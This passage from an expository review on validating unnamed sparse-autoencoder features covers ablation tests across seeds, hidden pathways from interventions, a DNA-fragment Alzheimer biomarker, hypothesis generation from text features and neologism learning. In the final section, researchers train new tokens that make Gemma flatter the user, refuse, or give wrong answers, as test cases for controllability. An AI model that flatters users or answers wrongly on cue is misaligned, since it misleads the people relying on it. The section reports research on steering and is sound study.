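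Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into numerical summaries. Li trained five autoencoders from different random starts in each of three settings, and sampled 128 features from each one. An algorithm then paired each feature with one in every other autoencoder, choosing the pairs so that their directions agreed as closely as possible overall. This gave 5 × 128 × 4 = 2,560 pairs per setting. Li ablated the two members of a pair separately, on the same 500 new images, and compared the changes in the network's output:

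$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\lVert\delta_{\text{match}}-\delta_{\text{first}}\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta_{\text{first}}\rVert^2}$$

Each $\delta$ is the change that one ablation causes, and the sums run over the images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. Suppose ablating the first feature changes two output numbers by (4, 0). A match that changes them by (3, 1) has an error of 2/16 = 0.125 and passes. One that changes them by (4, 3) has an error of 9/16 ≈ 0.56 and fails, because it changes the second number by 3 and the first ablation did not change it at all.

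| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, smaller dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Features that pass in all four other runs, of 640 | 50 (8%) | 211 (33%) | 368 (58%) |
| Pairs that pass with a random-direction dictionary, of 3,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The controls make the passes convincing. No pair passed when the second dictionary had random directions, and none of 4,608 passed when Li kept the trained dictionaries but shuffled the pairs. Only one of 5,120 pairs passed when the second autoencoder was trained on artificial data with the same overall correlations as the real activations. Closely matching encoder and decoder directions didn't guarantee a pass either, since 208 of the 512 pairs that had them at layer 6 of DINOv2 failed.

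Li also looked for a cheaper way to predict the result, using only what the two features add to the layer where the edit takes place. The error at that layer is

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the two directions, $\rho$ measures how well the features' activations agree across the images, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. If the directions and strengths are identical but $\rho$ is 0.8, the error is 1 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4. Such a pair would look perfect to someone comparing directions, but would probably fail. Using the same limit of 0.25, this formula gave the wrong answer for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. One of its mistakes persisted on a fresh set of images. The two features added similar vectors at the edited layer (an error of 0.18), but the later layers turned the small difference into a large one (0.45).

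This test needs no labels at any stage, which makes it valuable for unnamed concepts. Li later tried to name the sampled features using outlines of everyday objects that people had drawn on the images, but more than nine in ten features received no name. These aren't necessarily new concepts, because many may respond to textures or parts of objects, which have familiar names but weren't annotated. Matching names were also poor evidence that two features do the same thing. In the last setting, among the few pairs where both features had a name, the names agreed for all 165 pairs that passed the test and for 17 of the 18 that failed.

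The variation between settings makes a failure hard to interpret. The autoencoders for DINOv2's sixth layer used about 552 features at once, against 76 for the smaller dictionaries at layer 11, so the sixth layer's low pass rate may reflect these training choices as well as the network. A feature could also fail because the second run split it into several parts. Li checked for this by replacing the single matching feature with up to eight features, or with a weighted sum of all of them. Very few additional pairs passed. In the last setting, the number of passes rose from 1,790 to 1,795 with up to eight features and to 1,852 with the weighted sum.

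Passing the test is limited evidence too, because all the autoencoders in a setting could share an error. The experiment covers only image networks, so its percentages may not hold for language models.

### Edits that push activations outside their normal range

On ordinary inputs, a network's activations occupy only part of the space of possible values. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Satchel Grant and colleagues examine what happens when an experiment moves activations outside that part.

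A swap can produce unnatural activations even if the experimenter copies only natural values. Suppose the activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 0), so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that some swap will leave the natural region unless that region is a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. They also measured shifts of this kind in three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping along directions found by Boundless DAS. Amplification can move activations much further. Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15, well past the point at which Guo and colleagues' gradient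 predictions became inaccurate for most features.

Moving activations outside their normal range is sometimes harmless. In the toy network, adding (1, −2) to the activations changes the score by 1 − 1 = 0. If the rest of the network uses only that score, the change has no effect, however unusual the new activations are. Similarly, if later layers use only the sign of a quantity, replacing 3 with 1 has no effect, even if 1 never occurs in that context.

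The dangerous cases activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, parts of the network that stay inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind. They built a small network with four input activations and three hidden units, which classifies an input as A if the hidden units sum to a positive number. A and B each have two kinds of input. The experimenter subtracts the average B activations from the average A activations, giving (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adds this difference to each B input.

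| Input | Hidden units | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second kind | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either kind | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, edited | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, edited | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

The network now classifies both edited inputs as A, so the experiment seems to have found how it tells A from B. But the output alone doesn't show that, for the first kind of B, the change came entirely from the third unit, which is never active on a natural input.

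Computing the gradient would have given the researcher a reason to suspect a hidden pathway. On the first kind of B, all three hidden units are below the threshold at which they start to respond, so the gradient is zero and predicts no effect, but the real change is 0.5. Such a mismatch doesn't prove that a hidden pathway is responsible, because an ordinary unit switching on would also cause one, but it is a reason to check which units changed.

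An edit can also do damage that shows up only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the example with a third class, C, and a separate context signal. The edited B input is classified as A when this signal is below 0.75 and as C when it is above. Without the edit, no signal below 1 produces C. Someone who tested only signals below 0.75 would think the edit was safe.

A hidden pathway undermines the claim that the network itself uses a certain direction to recognise A, but not the weaker claim that adding this direction makes the network answer A. For an unnamed concept, the first claim is usually the interesting one.

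Grant and colleagues recommend testing the same edit in many contexts and reporting how far the edited activations stray from natural ones in ways that could affect the output. They also suggest moving edited activations to the nearest mixture of natural ones. This removes the spurious result in their example, but a mixture of natural activations is not always natural itself. The nearest mixture in the example is the average of the two A inputs, which the network doesn't classify as A either.

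Another of their remedies is to train the intervention to produce activations close to natural ones. On artificial data, interventions that kept activations closer to natural ones also worked better on classes not used to find them, and the distance from natural activations explained 73% of the variation in performance. But the training target is an average of natural activations in which the variable has the required value, so researchers can't compute it without specifying the variable. For an unnamed feature, they have to rely on simpler precautions, such as making small edits, copying feature values from real inputs rather than inventing extreme ones, and looking for units that become active only after the edit.

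### What a feature has earned after all three controls

A researcher can claim that the network uses something an unnamed feature captures, at least for the outputs and inputs in the experiment, if ablating the feature changes the output more than ablating the best candidates from random dictionaries, if its matches in new training runs reproduce the change, and if the change doesn't depend on activity that natural inputs never produce. Showing both stability and use in this way is demanding. In Li's least favourable setting, only 8% of the sampled features reproduced their effects in every other run.

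The consequences of failing a control depend on which control it is. Researchers have little reason to keep studying a feature that does no better than random directions. If a feature works in only one training run, the region around its direction may still deserve attention. If its effect depends on a hidden pathway, the feature may still be convenient for controlling the network, but the experiment doesn't show how the network normally works.

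A feature that passes every test could still represent a familiar concept that nobody has recognised, a mixture of two concepts, or a step in the network's internal bookkeeping. The three controls only require researchers to read and edit the feature's value. Researchers don't have to predict which new inputs will activate it, so they can complete all the experiments without learning what the concept is.

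## Prediction on new data and use in other tasks

Unlike ablation and steering, a prediction test requires researchers to say in advance which new inputs will activate a feature, or what else will be true of those inputs. In a test of predictive transfer, they turn the feature into a rule that works without the original network, then apply the rule unchanged to data that wasn't used to discover the feature. If the predictions succeed, the rule has captured a pattern that exists outside the network's activations, though it may not be the pattern the researchers had in mind.

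### From a feature to a fixed rule

The form of the rule depends on how much the researchers understand. If the feature seems to follow a measurable quantity, the rule can be a formula. If they can describe what activates the feature, the rule can be a written description that a person or a language model applies to new examples. If they can write neither, they can train a separate model to predict the feature's values from the raw inputs or, as the AlphaZero researchers did, teach the concept to a student network.

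A rule that predicts the feature's values on new inputs supports a claim about the feature's content. A rule that predicts an outcome nobody gave the network for those inputs, such as a doctor's diagnosis, supports the claim that the feature refers to something in the world. A rule can do one without the other. For example, "the word 'the' in a legal document" might predict a feature's values almost perfectly but not help predict who wins the case.

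Researchers often set aside a random part of a dataset for testing, as the neutrino team did with its simulated events. This protects against a rule that fits only chance patterns in the examples used to write it. But any flaw that runs through the whole dataset will also be in the part set aside. Data from another hospital, language or period provide a stricter test because they probably lack some of those flaws.

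A rule can also transfer well without adding new information. For example, a rule that tracks a patient's age will predict many diseases in any country. Researchers therefore need to check that the rule still improves predictions after accounting for known predictors.

### Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* is the developers' own account of an attempt to apply a finding from inside a network to new patients. Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter network that Prima Mente had trained on human DNA.

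Pleiades reads DNA sequences together with methylation, a chemical marking that helps control which genes are active. Part of its training data was cell-free DNA, the short fragments that dying cells release into the blood. A fragment's length reflects how the cell had packed its DNA and how it died. Prima Mente trained a second network on Pleiades's outputs to detect Alzheimer's disease, using blood samples from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had a clinical diagnosis, and the patients and controls were similar in age and sex.

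Goodfire first trained probes on Pleiades's last layer. The probes predicted a fragment's methylation and length accurately, but its position in the genome less well. To find out which information the diagnosis depended on, Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and used gradients to estimate each feature's contribution. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. Goodfire had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier research had linked it to the disease.

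The researchers also plotted how Pleiades represents DNA fragments of different lengths and found a U-shaped curve. They report that its shape changes near biologically important lengths, such as 167 base pairs, the length of DNA wrapped around one complex of packing proteins plus a short linker. This evidence is hard to assess because they describe 167 as a point of minimum curvature in one passage and as a peak in another.

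The researchers then built a classifier that doesn't need Pleiades. For each of 354 regions of the genome, they calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the median and the share of fragments in a given size range, which gave 2,478 candidate inputs. They resampled the training group 100 times and kept the 11 inputs that their selection procedure chose in at least 90 of the samples. They combined these 11 in a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. They tested the classifier on 25 people from OPTIMA, a separate cohort with a different age profile and method of diagnosis. They also put other kinds of input through the same selection procedure for comparison.

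| Inputs to the classifier | AUROC on the 25 new people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The interval for fragment length lies above 0.5, so this classifier probably does better than guessing. It is much less certain that length predicts the disease better than methylation does, or that adding methylation helps. With 25 people, one unusual patient can change the result considerably. If 12 of them were patients, ranking one below every control instead of above every control would lower the AUROC by 1/12, or about 0.08, which is more than the difference between 0.78 and 0.84.

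Goodfire also applied the final classifier to a dataset on Parkinson's disease, where it scored 0.51. The researchers think this may mean that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's, but it could also mean that the classifier doesn't work on samples from that dataset at all. Testing it on Alzheimer's patients from the same source would have helped distinguish these explanations.

Testing on a second cohort reduces the risk that a confounder explains the result, but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose staff in both studies stored patients' blood for longer than controls' blood, and storage changed the fragments. The classifier would then succeed in both cohorts without detecting anything about the disease. Goodfire converted each person's measurements into rankings to reduce differences between batches of samples, but says fragment length may still reflect either real pathology or a confounder. It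 describes the work as an early proof of concept, with validation in larger cohorts under way.

Researchers already use fragment length to look for cancer, and a laboratory can measure it in any blood sample. As with the weekday in the loan example, the discovery was that a known quantity might be relevant to a new question. Using a known quantity made the transfer test possible, because Goodfire could write the rule without first working out what an unfamiliar concept was. The test also provides more evidence about fragment length than about the nine features. The features responded to length in different ways, but the 11 inputs to the final classifier are ordinary measurements and don't reproduce any of them.

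### Biological features that match no annotation

Most features in biological networks have no ready-made measurement. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examined Geneformer and scGPT, two networks that learn from records of gene activity in single cells. For each feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated it most strongly and compared them with five databases of known pathways, protein interactions and gene regulation. This gave at least one match for 52% of Geneformer's 82,525 features and 31% of scGPT's 24,527.

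Kendiukhov then asked whether Geneformer's unmatched features were just noise. In the four layers examined, 95% to 98.5% of them belonged to groups of features that tend to be active together and that also include annotated features. This is weak evidence against noise because almost any feature would share a group with an annotated one. Kendiukhov points out that each layer has only 6 to 12 such groups, which together contain at least 96% of all features. Only 2% to 3% of the unmatched features formed clusters based on shared genes, and some of those clusters reflected well-known biology, such as the proteins that make up ribosomes.

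Kendiukhov used experiments that alter genes to test whether Geneformer had learned which genes control others, but did not use them to test the unmatched features. The experiments came from a published dataset in which researchers had reduced the activity of one gene at a time in a line of human cells. Some of these genes produce transcription factors, proteins that control other genes. If Geneformer had learned this control, reducing a transcription factor should mainly change the features linked to its known targets. Of 100 interventions, 92 changed at least one feature, but only 3 of the 48 transcription factors produced the expected pattern. Retraining the autoencoder on more varied tissue raised this to 5. The list of known targets is incomplete, so some transcription factors may have been wrongly counted as failures. Kendiukhov concludes that the network mostly represents which genes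 are active together rather than which genes control others.

The same kind of data could test an unmatched feature. Without naming the feature, a researcher could use its 20 genes to predict which interventions would raise or lower its value, then test those predictions on cells that weren't used to make them. Many of the predictions would probably fail, though, since features for known biology rarely responded as expected.

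Another advantage of genetic experiments for unnamed concepts is that experimenters know which cells they treated to disable a gene, even if nobody has a word for the resulting change in appearance. *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning* reports that features from networks trained on microscope images of cells recover cell types and genetic perturbations. If a feature separated treated cells from untreated ones in a new experiment, it would be tracking something real, provided the two groups didn't also differ in some accidental way, such as the plate on which they grew. The treatment record would provide a second way to detect the concept, which unnamed features normally lack.

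Medical records can serve a similar purpose. *Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* reports that features from a network trained on patient histories align with held-out diagnosis categories, but that the network groups conditions differently from the International Classification of Diseases, the standard system of diagnosis codes. Agreement with the codes can support only the features that fit the standard system. Researchers could test both those features and the network's different groupings by checking whether they predict an outcome such as survival.

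In *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026) looked for the visual features behind a network's predictions of mutations in EGFR, a gene that affects the choice of treatment for lung cancer. Two of the most influential features responded to hobnailing, in which tumour cells bulge into the open space of a gland. Across 530 patients, the features' correlations with the mutation were 0.189 and 0.330, or about 4% and 11% of the variation in mutation status. These patients came from the same archive as the slides used to train the autoencoder, though that training didn't use the mutation data. Kim and colleagues also compared the features with measured gene activity in tissue from two patients, and the strongest correlations they report were between 0.4 and 0.5.

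Pathologists already had the word "hobnailing", so the claimed discovery is again that a known concept has a new relevance. The same autoencoder also learned five features for folds in the tissue, which are artifacts of slide preparation. A feature that predicts an outcome could therefore reflect how a hospital prepares its slides.

### Turning text features into hypotheses

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces HypotheSAEs, a more routine way for social scientists to turn features into rules. The researcher starts with texts and an outcome, such as headlines and the number of clicks they received. An autoencoder finds features in numerical summaries of the texts, and a regression selects a small set that predicts the outcome. A language model then compares texts that activate each feature strongly with texts that activate it weakly,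 and writes a description such as "mentions being surprised or shocked". Each description is a hypothesis about what affects the outcome.

The description is never a perfect substitute for the feature. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much predictive power the substitution can cost. Let $Z$ be 1 when the feature is active on a text, let $\hat Z$ be 1 when the text fits the description, and let the outcome be a number from 0 to 1. $S(Z)$ is the difference in average outcome between texts with $Z=1$ and texts with $Z=0$, ignoring its sign, and $S(\hat Z)$ is the same quantity for the description. Then

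$$|S(\hat Z)-S(Z)|\le\frac{1-\min(\text{recall},\text{precision})}{\min\big(P(\hat Z=0),\,P(Z=0)\big)}$$

Recall is the share of feature-activating texts that fit the description, and precision is the share of texts fitting the description that activate the feature. Suppose both are 0.9, and the feature and the description each apply to 5% of texts. The right side is then 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105. If the feature makes a difference of 0.30, the description must make a difference of at least about 0.30 − 0.105 = 0.195.

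The guarantee is less useful for small effects. For a feature that makes a difference of 0.16, recall and precision would both have to exceed about 0.85 for the theorem to guarantee that the description has any predictive power. The guarantee also offers little for a concept that people can't describe, because no description would have high recall and precision. A feature for such a concept might predict clicks very well, but HypotheSAEs could not turn it into a usable hypothesis.

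Movva and colleagues generated 20 hypotheses for each of three datasets: headlines from the website Upworthy, speeches in the US Congress and restaurant reviews. A second language model, which saw only the descriptions, marked which held-out texts fitted each hypothesis. Of the 60 hypotheses, 45 were statistically significant after correction for the 20 tests per dataset. Three other methods produced 20 to 24 significant hypotheses. Most individual effects were weak. For headlines, the best hypothesis had an AUROC of only 0.58, and all 20 together reached 0.69.

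The method also added to earlier findings. Previous research had listed 300 phrases that distinguish Republican from Democratic speeches. When Movva and colleagues generated a larger set of hypotheses about the speeches, 33 were significant, and 28 remained significant after they controlled for the phrases. All 15 significant hypotheses about headlines also remained significant in a similar comparison with five hypotheses from earlier work.

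These results show that the descriptions capture patterns that hold beyond the examples used to find them. But the held-out headlines came from the same website and the held-out speeches from the same Congress, so the patterns might not hold elsewhere. Upworthy randomly chose which version of a headline each visitor saw, so a difference in clicks comes from the headlines rather than the visitors. Still, two headlines usually differ in several ways, so the randomisation doesn't prove that surprise caused the clicks.

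A later paper, *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026), lets the researcher account for such other differences when selecting features, which can reverse a result. Suppose a feature is active in 60% of Democratic and 50% of Republican speeches on health, and in 20% of Democratic and 10% of Republican speeches on defence. If Democrats gave 100 speeches on health and 900 on defence, while Republicans gave 900 on health and 100 on defence, the feature would be active in 24% of all Democratic speeches and 46% of all Republican ones. An analysis that ignored the topic would link the feature to Republicans, even though it is more common among Democrats on both topics.

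Large dictionaries also bring back false acceptances, since about 5% of unrelated features will pass a 5% significance test by chance. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) proposes testing the features with statistical methods designed for many hypotheses at once. Its autoencoder is trained on a separate collection of texts, so the features are fixed before anyone examines the data under study.

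Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), the same five researchers who developed HypotheSAEs, argue more generally in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that autoencoders are most useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for. They explain that an "unknown" concept may be familiar once somebody sees it. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is without having guessed that it predicts clicks. The success of HypotheSAEs is therefore strong evidence that features can reveal overlooked relationships, but it provides little evidence about whether they can reveal concepts that people lack.

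### Sparse features against simpler methods

If an autoencoder's features correspond to the concepts a network uses, they might also be useful inputs for other tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this by training classifiers for 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, they selected the autoencoder features whose average values differed most between the two classes, then trained a logistic regression on up to 128 of them. They compared this approach with five standard methods that used the language model's activations directly.

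Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method on validation data and then measured its performance on separate test data, because choosing on the test data would have favoured the larger set of methods. They did this once with only the standard methods and once with the autoencoder classifiers added. With plenty of balanced training data, the procedure chose an autoencoder classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding these classifiers also brought no meaningful improvement when training examples were few or one class was rare. In a direct comparison, the autoencoder classifiers did no better than logistic regression on the raw activations when some of the labels were wrong.

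An earlier report from Anthropic found a small advantage for autoencoder features. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that a weak comparison may explain it. Their own autoencoder classifiers beat the standard methods in only 2.2% of comparisons when every method used just the last token of each text. The share rose to 19.6% when the autoencoder classifiers could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. It fell to 8.7% once the standard methods could also use the whole text, through a classifier that learns which positions matter, so most of the apparent advantage came from using more of the text.

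According to Peng and colleagues' summary, AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, gave similar results for 500 concepts in a smaller model. Four simpler methods, including logistic regression and asking a language model, detected the concepts better than autoencoder features did. To test steering, the researchers increased the feature that best predicted a concept and checked whether the model's answer was fluent, relevant and about that concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt and further training on suitable examples both worked better. In response to such findings, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave autoencoder research a lower priority. Peng and colleagues also cite more favourable later results, including work by Arad and colleagues on steering.

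Peng and colleagues argue that these benchmarks measure the wrong thing for discovery, because every task begins with a known concept. A standard classifier needs labelled examples, which nobody has for an unidentified concept. This is a good reply to the claim that autoencoders are useless, but the benchmarks are still relevant to how much to trust an individual feature. If even the best features for a known concept miss information that a simple classifier can find in the same activations, a feature for an unknown concept is probably incomplete too.

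### How a confounded feature can predict well

In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, a single feature distinguished text written by ChatGPT from text written by people with an AUROC of 0.82. The feature mainly responded to full stops and other punctuation, rather than to an unnamed concept of machine style. In this dataset, ChatGPT's texts more often ended with a full stop, while the human texts more often ended with a space.

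Held-out data from the same source would not expose the mistake. For a feature that is either on or off and sometimes active on the wrong class, the earlier formula for AUROC becomes

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1+t-f}{2}$$

where $t$ is the share of machine texts that activate it and $f$ is the share of human texts that do. If 90% of the machine texts and 26% of the human ones ended with a full stop, the AUROC would be (1 + 0.90 − 0.26)/2 = 0.82, and it would stay at about 0.82 however many new texts came from the same collection. In a collection where everyone ended with a full stop, $t$ and $f$ would be equal and the AUROC would fall to 0.5.

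Testing a feature on deliberately altered data can also show that it represents something narrower than it seemed to. One feature identified sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64. The feature was most active on the English phrase and wasn't active on the French translation at all, so it represented something closer to the English phrase than to the concept of a living room.

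A feature can be good even when its description is wrong. One feature picked out Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, but a language model had described it as responding to the names of researchers and scientific authors. Predictions based on that description would probably have failed, leading people to reject a good feature. If nobody can describe a feature accurately, failed predictions may therefore result from the description rather than the feature.

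The human labels can be wrong as well, so a feature that doesn't match them may sometimes be more accurate than they are. One feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences but often didn't match the labels in a standard grammar dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from the dataset's label on 25% of them. On those sentences, the feature matched the vote more often than a logistic regression on the raw activations did. The vote can be wrong too, but many of the disputed sentences do look ungrammatical.

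Simpler tools could have found some of these problems. After finding the flaw with the autoencoder, Kantamneni and colleagues ran an ordinary classifier for machine-written text over 2.8 million tokens and found that it also responded most strongly to punctuation. They note that a classifier has only one direction to examine, while an autoencoder can separate several features that each contribute to a prediction.

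### When several features predict together

Good performance by a group of features is weaker evidence about each feature in it. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained autoencoders on two image networks using CT and MRI scans from ten institutions. They then tried to identify anatomy from a few features in scans from three institutions excluded from training. Ten features kept 87.8% of the performance of BiomedParse, a medical network, and 82.4% of that of DINOv3, a general one.

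These percentages make the loss look smaller than it is because an AUROC of 0.5 requires no information.

| | BiomedParse | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC with the full representation | 0.907 | 0.912 |
| AUROC with ten features (calculated from the percentages) | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Share of the full AUROC | 87.8% | 82.4% |
| Share of the improvement over guessing | 73% | 61% |

Wesp and colleagues report results as a percentage of the trained network's score, a measure on which guessing would get 55%. Features from a version of BiomedParse with random weights reached AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.65, or roughly 70%. The ten features did clearly better than both guessing and the random-weight features on scans from new institutions, so they carry useful information about anatomy.

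This doesn't show that any of them is a single concept. If two features were replaced with their sum and difference, as with the speech and music in the audio example, a classifier with adjusted weights would make exactly the same predictions. The group's performance is therefore evidence that the information lies somewhere in the space the features span, but not that these features divide that space correctly.

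Wesp and colleagues also tested features individually. A model wrote a description of each of the 250 features that scored highest for coherence. A separate copy of the model then saw images that activate the feature and had to pick the right description from five. It ranked the right one first for 141 of BiomedParse's features and 170 of DINOv3's. Guessing would get 50 right on average. This is better evidence about single features than the anatomy scores, but the test covers only features chosen for their coherence, and the copy may share the original model's mistakes.

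Two groups of features can predict the same thing for different reasons. If ten features each respond to the liver at a different height in the body, the autoencoder has split a familiar concept into parts. If they respond to the kidneys, the spine and the lower ribs, the classifier may be inferring the liver from its surroundings. Both groups could score equally well on ordinary scans. Images from patients whose organs lie in unusual positions would distinguish the two explanations, because only features for the liver itself should respond wherever the liver lies.

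## Giving the concept a new word and testing the definition

HypotheSAEs can test a feature only after a model has described it. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt and colleagues instead propose giving the concept a new word first, then using the word to work out what it means.

Hewitt and colleagues treat interpretability as a communication problem. Chess players can discuss a game quickly because they share words such as "fork" and "pin", and people who study a machine's concepts would need similar shorthand. A useful word has to be general enough to reuse, unlike a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, but more specific than "thing". People can then combine it with the rest of the language, for example by asking for an answer that does not have the quality it names, or one that has it but is shorter. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge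 that referring to a concept isn't the same as understanding it. A name also doesn't provide a rule for which inputs the concept covers, and the swap tests need such a rule.

### Training a word while the model stays fixed

A language model first converts each input token into an embedding, a list of numbers looked up in a table. Neologism learning adds one new entry to this table and trains only that entry. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tried this on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*.

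For each concept, they had a stronger model answer 700 questions in a particular way, such as in a single sentence, three times each, which gave 2,100 examples. They added "Give me a ~ answer" to each question, with the new token in place of the tilde, and paired each of the stronger model's answers with an ordinary answer from the model being trained. Training then adjusted the new token's embedding to make the stronger model's answer more probable, both in absolute terms and relative to the ordinary one. Because the rest of the model is frozen, it behaves as before whenever the prompt doesn't contain the new word.

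The researchers measured success on 100 new questions by the share of the gap that the word closes:

$$\text{gap closed}=\frac{x-x_{\text{base}}}{x_{\text{train}}-x_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $x$ is the average score of the answers under test, $x_{\text{base}}$ is the average for ordinary answers and $x_{\text{train}}$ is the average for the training examples. Gemma's ordinary answers had 42.9 sentences on average, and the single-sentence examples had 1.2. A prompt that brought the average down to 7 would close 35.9/41.7, or 86%, of the gap. A figure above 100% means the answers went further than the examples did.

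Across seven simple concepts, the new words closed 92% of the gap on average. They also worked for more specific concepts from AxBench, such as references to islands. On four of the five AxBench concepts, Gemma scored about as well with the new word as with a written description of the concept.

That comparison matters because a trained word is only useful as evidence if it does something a plain request doesn't. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained two words on another open model, Mistral 7B. The word for answers under 50 words closed 95.5% of the gap, compared with 94.8% for the written instructions that had produced its training examples. The word for answers suited to children closed 69.2%, compared with 85.7% for its instructions. For these two concepts, which people can already state,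 the new word controlled the model about as well as ordinary English or somewhat worse.

A trained embedding may also fail to behave like a word outside the sentence used to train it. When Hewitt and colleagues rephrased the requests for five of their concepts, the share of the gap closed fell from 101% to 75%. Training on 16 phrasings, six of them negative, raised it to 96%. They also noticed that training could make the new embeddings unusually large, which raises concern about the unnatural activations that Grant and colleagues described. A penalty on size didn't harm the results, and with it the share rose to 105%.

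### Asking the model for a definition

Gemma was trained without any description of the new words, but it can still answer questions about them. Hewitt and colleagues call this self-verbalization. They asked Gemma for synonyms of a new word, a description of the answers the word produces, and an instruction that would produce the same behaviour. They also wrote the opening words of each reply so that Gemma would comply. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, then condensed Gemma's replies to 12 such questions into a single instruction.

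A fluent definition could easily be made up, so the researchers tested each one with plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the prompt with the definition or a synonym and measured how much of the gap the replacement closed.

| Concept | New word | Written definition | Best single-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | 24% ("voluminous") |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 58% ("identical") |
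| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% ("statement") |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% ("single") |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% ("unparalleled") |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% ("nonfunctional") |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% ("tiny") |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The definition for flattery clearly succeeds. It is an instruction to open with a warm compliment about the user's intelligence or the brilliance of the question, and anyone who read it could predict the resulting answers. The synonym figures overstate the synonyms' success because they are for the best of several candidates, chosen after the test.

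The definition for "like" failed. Gemma described these answers as focused on a single, isolated thought, and its synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "alone". The written definition did mention using "like" as a filler, but Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini picked this up from how often Gemma used the word in its replies. If so, the only accurate part of the definition came from Gemma's behaviour rather than its description of that behaviour.

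"Solitary" probably comes from how training began. Each new embedding started as a copy of an existing word's embedding, which was "single" for this concept and "accurate" for short answers. Gemma's synonyms for the short-answer word included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". Asking for an "accurate" answer closes 27% of the gap without any training, so part of a synonym's success may be unrelated to what training added to the new word's embedding. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* reports a similar problem in a 2026 study of models that handle both images and text. When asked directly about a learned token, the model usually described the token that training had started from. A researcher could check for this by training the word several times from unrelated starting points and trusting only the parts of the definition that recur.

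### Synonyms that only a model understands

Plug-in evaluation came from an odd result. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the single-sentence word, the response included "lack", along with a claim that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". They then asked Gemma ordinary questions followed by "Give me a lack answer", and its average answer length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its "lack" recipe for tiramisu listed three ingredients and ended with "Repeat." Gemini 2.5 Flash had never been trained on the new word, but its median answer length fell from 37 sentences to 4.

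Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that reproduces the behaviour even though people see no connection. Another of Gemma's suggestions, "record", left the length at 42.8 sentences, so the effect isn't simply due to asking for a strange kind of answer. The transfer to Gemini suggests that the association isn't limited to one network, though two models from the same company may have learned it from similar data.

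It is less certain that the synonym is machine-only. Hewitt and colleagues relied on their own judgment that "lack" had little to do with short answers, but a reader might reasonably guess that a "lack answer" is one that lacks detail. To establish that people can't follow a synonym, researchers would have to show it to some and ask them to predict the answers.

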